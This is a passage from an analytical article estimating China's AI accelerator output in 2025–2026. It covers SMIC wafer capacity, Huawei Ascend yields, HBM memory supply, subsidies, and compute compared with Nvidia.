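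American Affairs also repeats a calculation that 100,000 wafers with 30 good dies each would make three million AI chips a year, and treats this as an upper limit. But its capacity figure of 100,000 wafers is monthly, so three million is the number of good dies made in a month. A year's output would be 36 million dies, enough for 18 million chips with two dies each.

Huawei is also building its own fabs, two in Shenzhen and one in Dongguan, according to American Affairs. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Huawei had bought more than $9 billion of tools, and cited reports that its fabs could together outproduce SMIC in 2026. American Affairs, by contrast, forecast that the fabs would struggle into 2026 to reach commercial yields even at 14 nm, before moving on to a process like TSMC's 7 nm. In its assessment, SMIC can expand its advanced production sooner than Huawei.

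Hua Hong, which used to make only older types of chips, may offer a faster way to add capacity. According to TrendForce, central and local governments have pressed it to join advanced production. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 manufacturing processes to Hua Hong's group at the government's direction rather than by choice. The licenses could save Hua Hong years of development.

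### Dies from TSMC and dies from SMIC

Huawei's shipments before 2026 are poor evidence of what SMIC can make, because they included dies made by TSMC. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of US export controls. Huawei bought them as 7 nm wafers through the chip designer Sophgo, and Epoch AI estimates that the wafers were worth roughly $500 million.

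Those dies could have filled every Ascend chip that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and forecast 805,000 for 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. With one die per 910B and two per 910C, the 2024 chips contained at most 0.76 million dies and the 2025 chips about 1.46 million. Even if a fifth of the packages failed, Huawei would have used no more than 2.8 million dies over the two years.

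Huawei used SMIC dies as well as TSMC ones. In 2024, Patel and colleagues wrote that SMIC had already processed tens of thousands of wafers of the Ascend's main die. But a teardown cited by Epoch AI found TSMC dies in the 910C, and nobody has published the overall split between the two suppliers.

Estimates of total Ascend output also vary, partly because some are plans and others are forecasts. According to TrendForce, the Financial Times reported a plan to make 100,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs in 2025. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* repeats a Bloomberg report of Huawei's plan for 2026.

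| Year | Source | Ascend chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | US government estimate, made in China only | No more than 200,000 |
| 2025 | Huawei's plan, via TrendForce | 400,000 |
| 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 805,000 |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 800,000 |
| 2026 | Huawei's plan, via IEEE ComSoc | About 600,000 910Cs, and up to 1.6 million dies for all models |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | 1.5 million |

The US government's figure of 200,000 and the 800,000 could both be right for 2025 if most of the dies came from TSMC, though Patel and colleagues consider 200,000 far too low. According to Epoch AI, the Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips in 2026. Those chips would need about three million dies, nearly twice the number in the earlier plan.

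### From wafer starts to finished accelerators

SMIC planned to start processing 7,000 wafers of 910B dies a month in 2025, according to Morgan Stanley figures in coverage that huemens reproduces.

1. Over a year, that is 84,000 wafers.
2. Each wafer holds about 80 whole dies of 665 mm², or 6.7 million in all.
3. At a 30% yield, 2.0 million of them work.
4. Two dies go into each 910C, so there are enough for 1.0 million chips.
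5. If one package in five fails, as Epoch AI assumes, about 806,000 accelerators remain.

Patel and colleagues' figure for 2025 is 805,000, but the match is a coincidence. The calculation assumes that SMIC made every die and that every chip was a 910C, but Huawei also had millions of TSMC dies and sold some 910Bs. So either SMIC made fewer working dies than Morgan Stanley's figures imply, or Huawei stored a large number. Patel and colleagues favour the second explanation. They expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, many of which Huawei could not finish because it lacked memory.

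The Ascend 950 is a better test because Huawei cannot build it from its old stock of larger TSMC dies. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes 1.07 million of these chips. The table shows how many wafers they would take, assuming 143 whole dies per wafer, two dies per chip and the same 20% packaging loss.

| Yield of each die | Finished chips per wafer | Wafers a month | Share of 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
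| 35% | 20 | 4,500 | 7% |
| 20% | 11 | 7,800 | 13% |
| 10% | 6 | 15,600 | 26% |
| 5% | 3 | 31,200 | 52% |

The bottom row is unlikely because SMIC has other customers to supply. If Huawei needs 40 million working Kirin processors a year and their yield is 70%, they take about 11,000 more wafers a month. With the Ascends at a 5% yield, Huawei's total comes to 42,000 wafers a month, while SMIC's capacity probably averaged a little over 50,000 during the year. Fifteen chipmakers were competing for SMIC's 7 nm-class wafers in July, according to *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026). One of them, Cambricon, was aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026, Tom's Hardware reported.

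If Epoch AI's count of 950s is about right, the yield is probably at least 10%. At such yields, SMIC could have made enough dies for Huawei with at most a quarter of its advanced capacity.

### Memory

Each 910C uses eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks before US controls took effect at the end of 2024, including 7 million from Samsung in the final month, according to Patel and colleagues. That was enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

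In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that this stockpile would soon run out. They expected CXMT to make about two million stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and thought Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends that year. They estimated that SMIC could have supplied the dies for over five million if memory had not been a constraint.

Huawei got around part of the shortage by designing a chip that does not need HBM. Epoch AI divides the 2026 total as follows:

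| Chip | Memory | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, similar to that in phones | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The estimate for Chinese HBM is close to what Patel and colleagues predicted. They were wrong about the total mainly because they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading AI models. The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI derived them from unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors and calls them highly speculative.

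Slower memory reduces performance. The 950PR moves 1.6 terabytes of data a second, half as much as the 910C, so Huawei sells it for processing prompts. The 950DT, which has HBM, is suited to generating the answer, because that stage requires the chip to read the model's data repeatedly.

Chinese HBM production is growing quickly from a low base. SemiAnalysis figures used by Epoch AI put CXMT's HBM lines at 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. American Affairs is more cautious about how much of that will be usable, because HBM makers lose some output when they make the DRAM, some when they drill connections through it and more when they stack it. It also expects CXMT to make mostly older types of HBM in 2026.

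Liang and Li instead argue that SMIC's wafer capacity is a more immediate limit on China's attempt to replace Nvidia than chip design is. That is surely right for a small designer with a finished chip and no place in SMIC's queue. Huawei, however, has priority because the central government has pressed SMIC to give Huawei most of its advanced capacity, according to American Affairs. Wafers also matter more as Huawei builds more chips with slower memory, because memory then limits its production less.

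### Packaging, other tools and staff

Packaging looks easier for China. JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have assembled chips for foreign companies for decades, and Epoch AI finds that US rules don't control most of the tools for bonding dies together. But the packages are becoming harder to make. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to raise transistor density by only about 20%. Huawei will therefore need larger dies or more dies per package to get most of its planned fourfold performance gain by 2028, so each failed package will waste more good silicon.

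From 2030, Huawei also wants to stack the processor dies in its Ascend chips, a method it calls LogicFolding. Each stack needs at least two good dies. If Huawei can't test the dies before bonding them, half of the stacks made from phone-sized dies would work at the defect density in Epoch AI's example, but only about 1% of those made from 800 mm² dies would. Stacking also uses twice as much silicon for a given chip area, so it would increase demand for wafers and scanners.

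Chinese toolmakers have adapted their etching, deposition and cleaning machines to multi-patterning, and American Affairs expects that by 2028 new Chinese fabs will be able to run with half of their tools made in China. According to Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, the main exceptions apart from lithography are the best measuring tools. Their absence could hold yields down, because engineers cannot correct an overlay error or a film thickness that they cannot measure well. Software is another difficulty. Huawei cannot use the leading American chip-design programs, and Ahmad and Wagner found only one library of standard logic cells in the Kirin 9030, where TSMC's N6 offers two.

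Skilled staff may be harder to add than buildings. American Affairs describes growing resentment of Huawei in the industry because its affiliates hire engineers away from other Chinese chip companies. An engineer who moves from SMIC to a Huawei fab does not increase the country's supply of engineers, and the move could temporarily lower China's output if the engineer leaves a working line to start up an unfinished one.

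### Whether subsidy makes low yields affordable

Huawei can probably afford low yields. At an illustrative $10,000 per wafer, the silicon in each Ascend 950 costs about $500 at a 35% yield, $900 at 20% and $3,500 at 5%. Epoch AI assumes the 950DT sells for about $20,000. Even at a 5% yield, the wafers for all 1.07 million Ascend 950s would cost about $3.7 billion.

Morgan Stanley's cost estimates are much higher, at 50,000 yuan (about $7,000) for a 910B and 110,000 yuan (about $15,000) for a 910C. With a $10,000 wafer and a 30% yield, the silicon in a 910B would cost only about $400. The bank must have assumed far more expensive wafers, or most of its estimate must cover memory, packaging and other costs. If the Financial Times' sources are right, Huawei's Ascend line was already profitable at a yield of nearly 40%.

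The Chinese state could cover much larger losses. The third phase of its main chip fund has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), and a venture fund launched in late 2025 aims to raise up to 1 trillion yuan. Both funds also have to support many other companies. American Affairs reports that the chip fund has been slow to pay out because officials have been cautious since earlier corruption scandals.

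SMIC needs less help than it once did. Its revenue reached $3.0 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and its net profit rose 262% from a year earlier to $479 million, according to Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026). James (2026) reported in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that the company was using 93.7% of its capacity and raising prices. Revenue rose again to $3.19 billion in the third quarter, according to Ma (2026) in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*.

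These profits don't show that SMIC makes AI processors cheaply. The company attributed its third-quarter growth to power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers, which support AI servers but mostly don't need a 7 nm process. Hsiao likewise finds that Chinese foundries can make money on mature chips. SMIC can use that money to support its advanced lines, and its AI chip customers have few other suppliers.

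Electricity is unlikely to hold China back either. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that in less than six months China could connect data centres to multi-gigawatt substations built for aluminium plants.

### Total computing power

Counting chips understates Nvidia's lead over Huawei, because each Huawei Ascend chip does much less computation than an Nvidia chip. Epoch AI converts both companies' 2026 output into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022, by comparing the chips' peak calculating speeds.

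| 2026 estimate | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100 equivalents | 0.88 million | 23 million |
| H100 equivalents per chip | 0.6 | 3.9 |

Huawei's total is just under 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% within Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges. The comparison leaves out Cambricon and other Chinese designers, as well as Google, AMD and other American ones. In practice, Huawei's figure is probably somewhat lower than 4%, because its less mature software leaves its chips idle more of the time. But Huawei can connect far more chips into one system than Nvidia does, which helps with some kinds of work.

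China could in principle print enough silicon to match Nvidia's 2026 output of 23 million H100 equivalents. An Ascend 950 is equivalent to about half an H100, so China would need about 46 million of them. At a 20% yield, making that many would take roughly 330,000 wafers a month, more than five times SMIC's advanced capacity. At 60 exposures per wafer, this would occupy 140 to 240 immersion scanners, or 41 to 70% of China's fleet, and N+3 may need more exposures. China would also have to build the fabs and divert the scanners from making memory and mature chips. Getting enough memory would be harder still, since Chinese HBM can supply only about 240,000 Ascends in 2026.

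The balance between memory and wafers should change by the end of the decade. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Huawei now expects to have its Ascend 960DT chip ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026).

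Epoch AI calculates that, in an optimistic case for Chinese memory, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects from Nvidia in 2028. That output would require many wafers because SMIC's density is improving slowly. If later chips deliver as much computing per square millimetre as the Ascend 950, and 20% of dies work, Huawei would need about 175,000 to 260,000 wafers a month, two to three times what Patel and colleagues expect SMIC to have in 2027. Wafers, and the scanners that print them, could then limit Huawei's output more than memory does.
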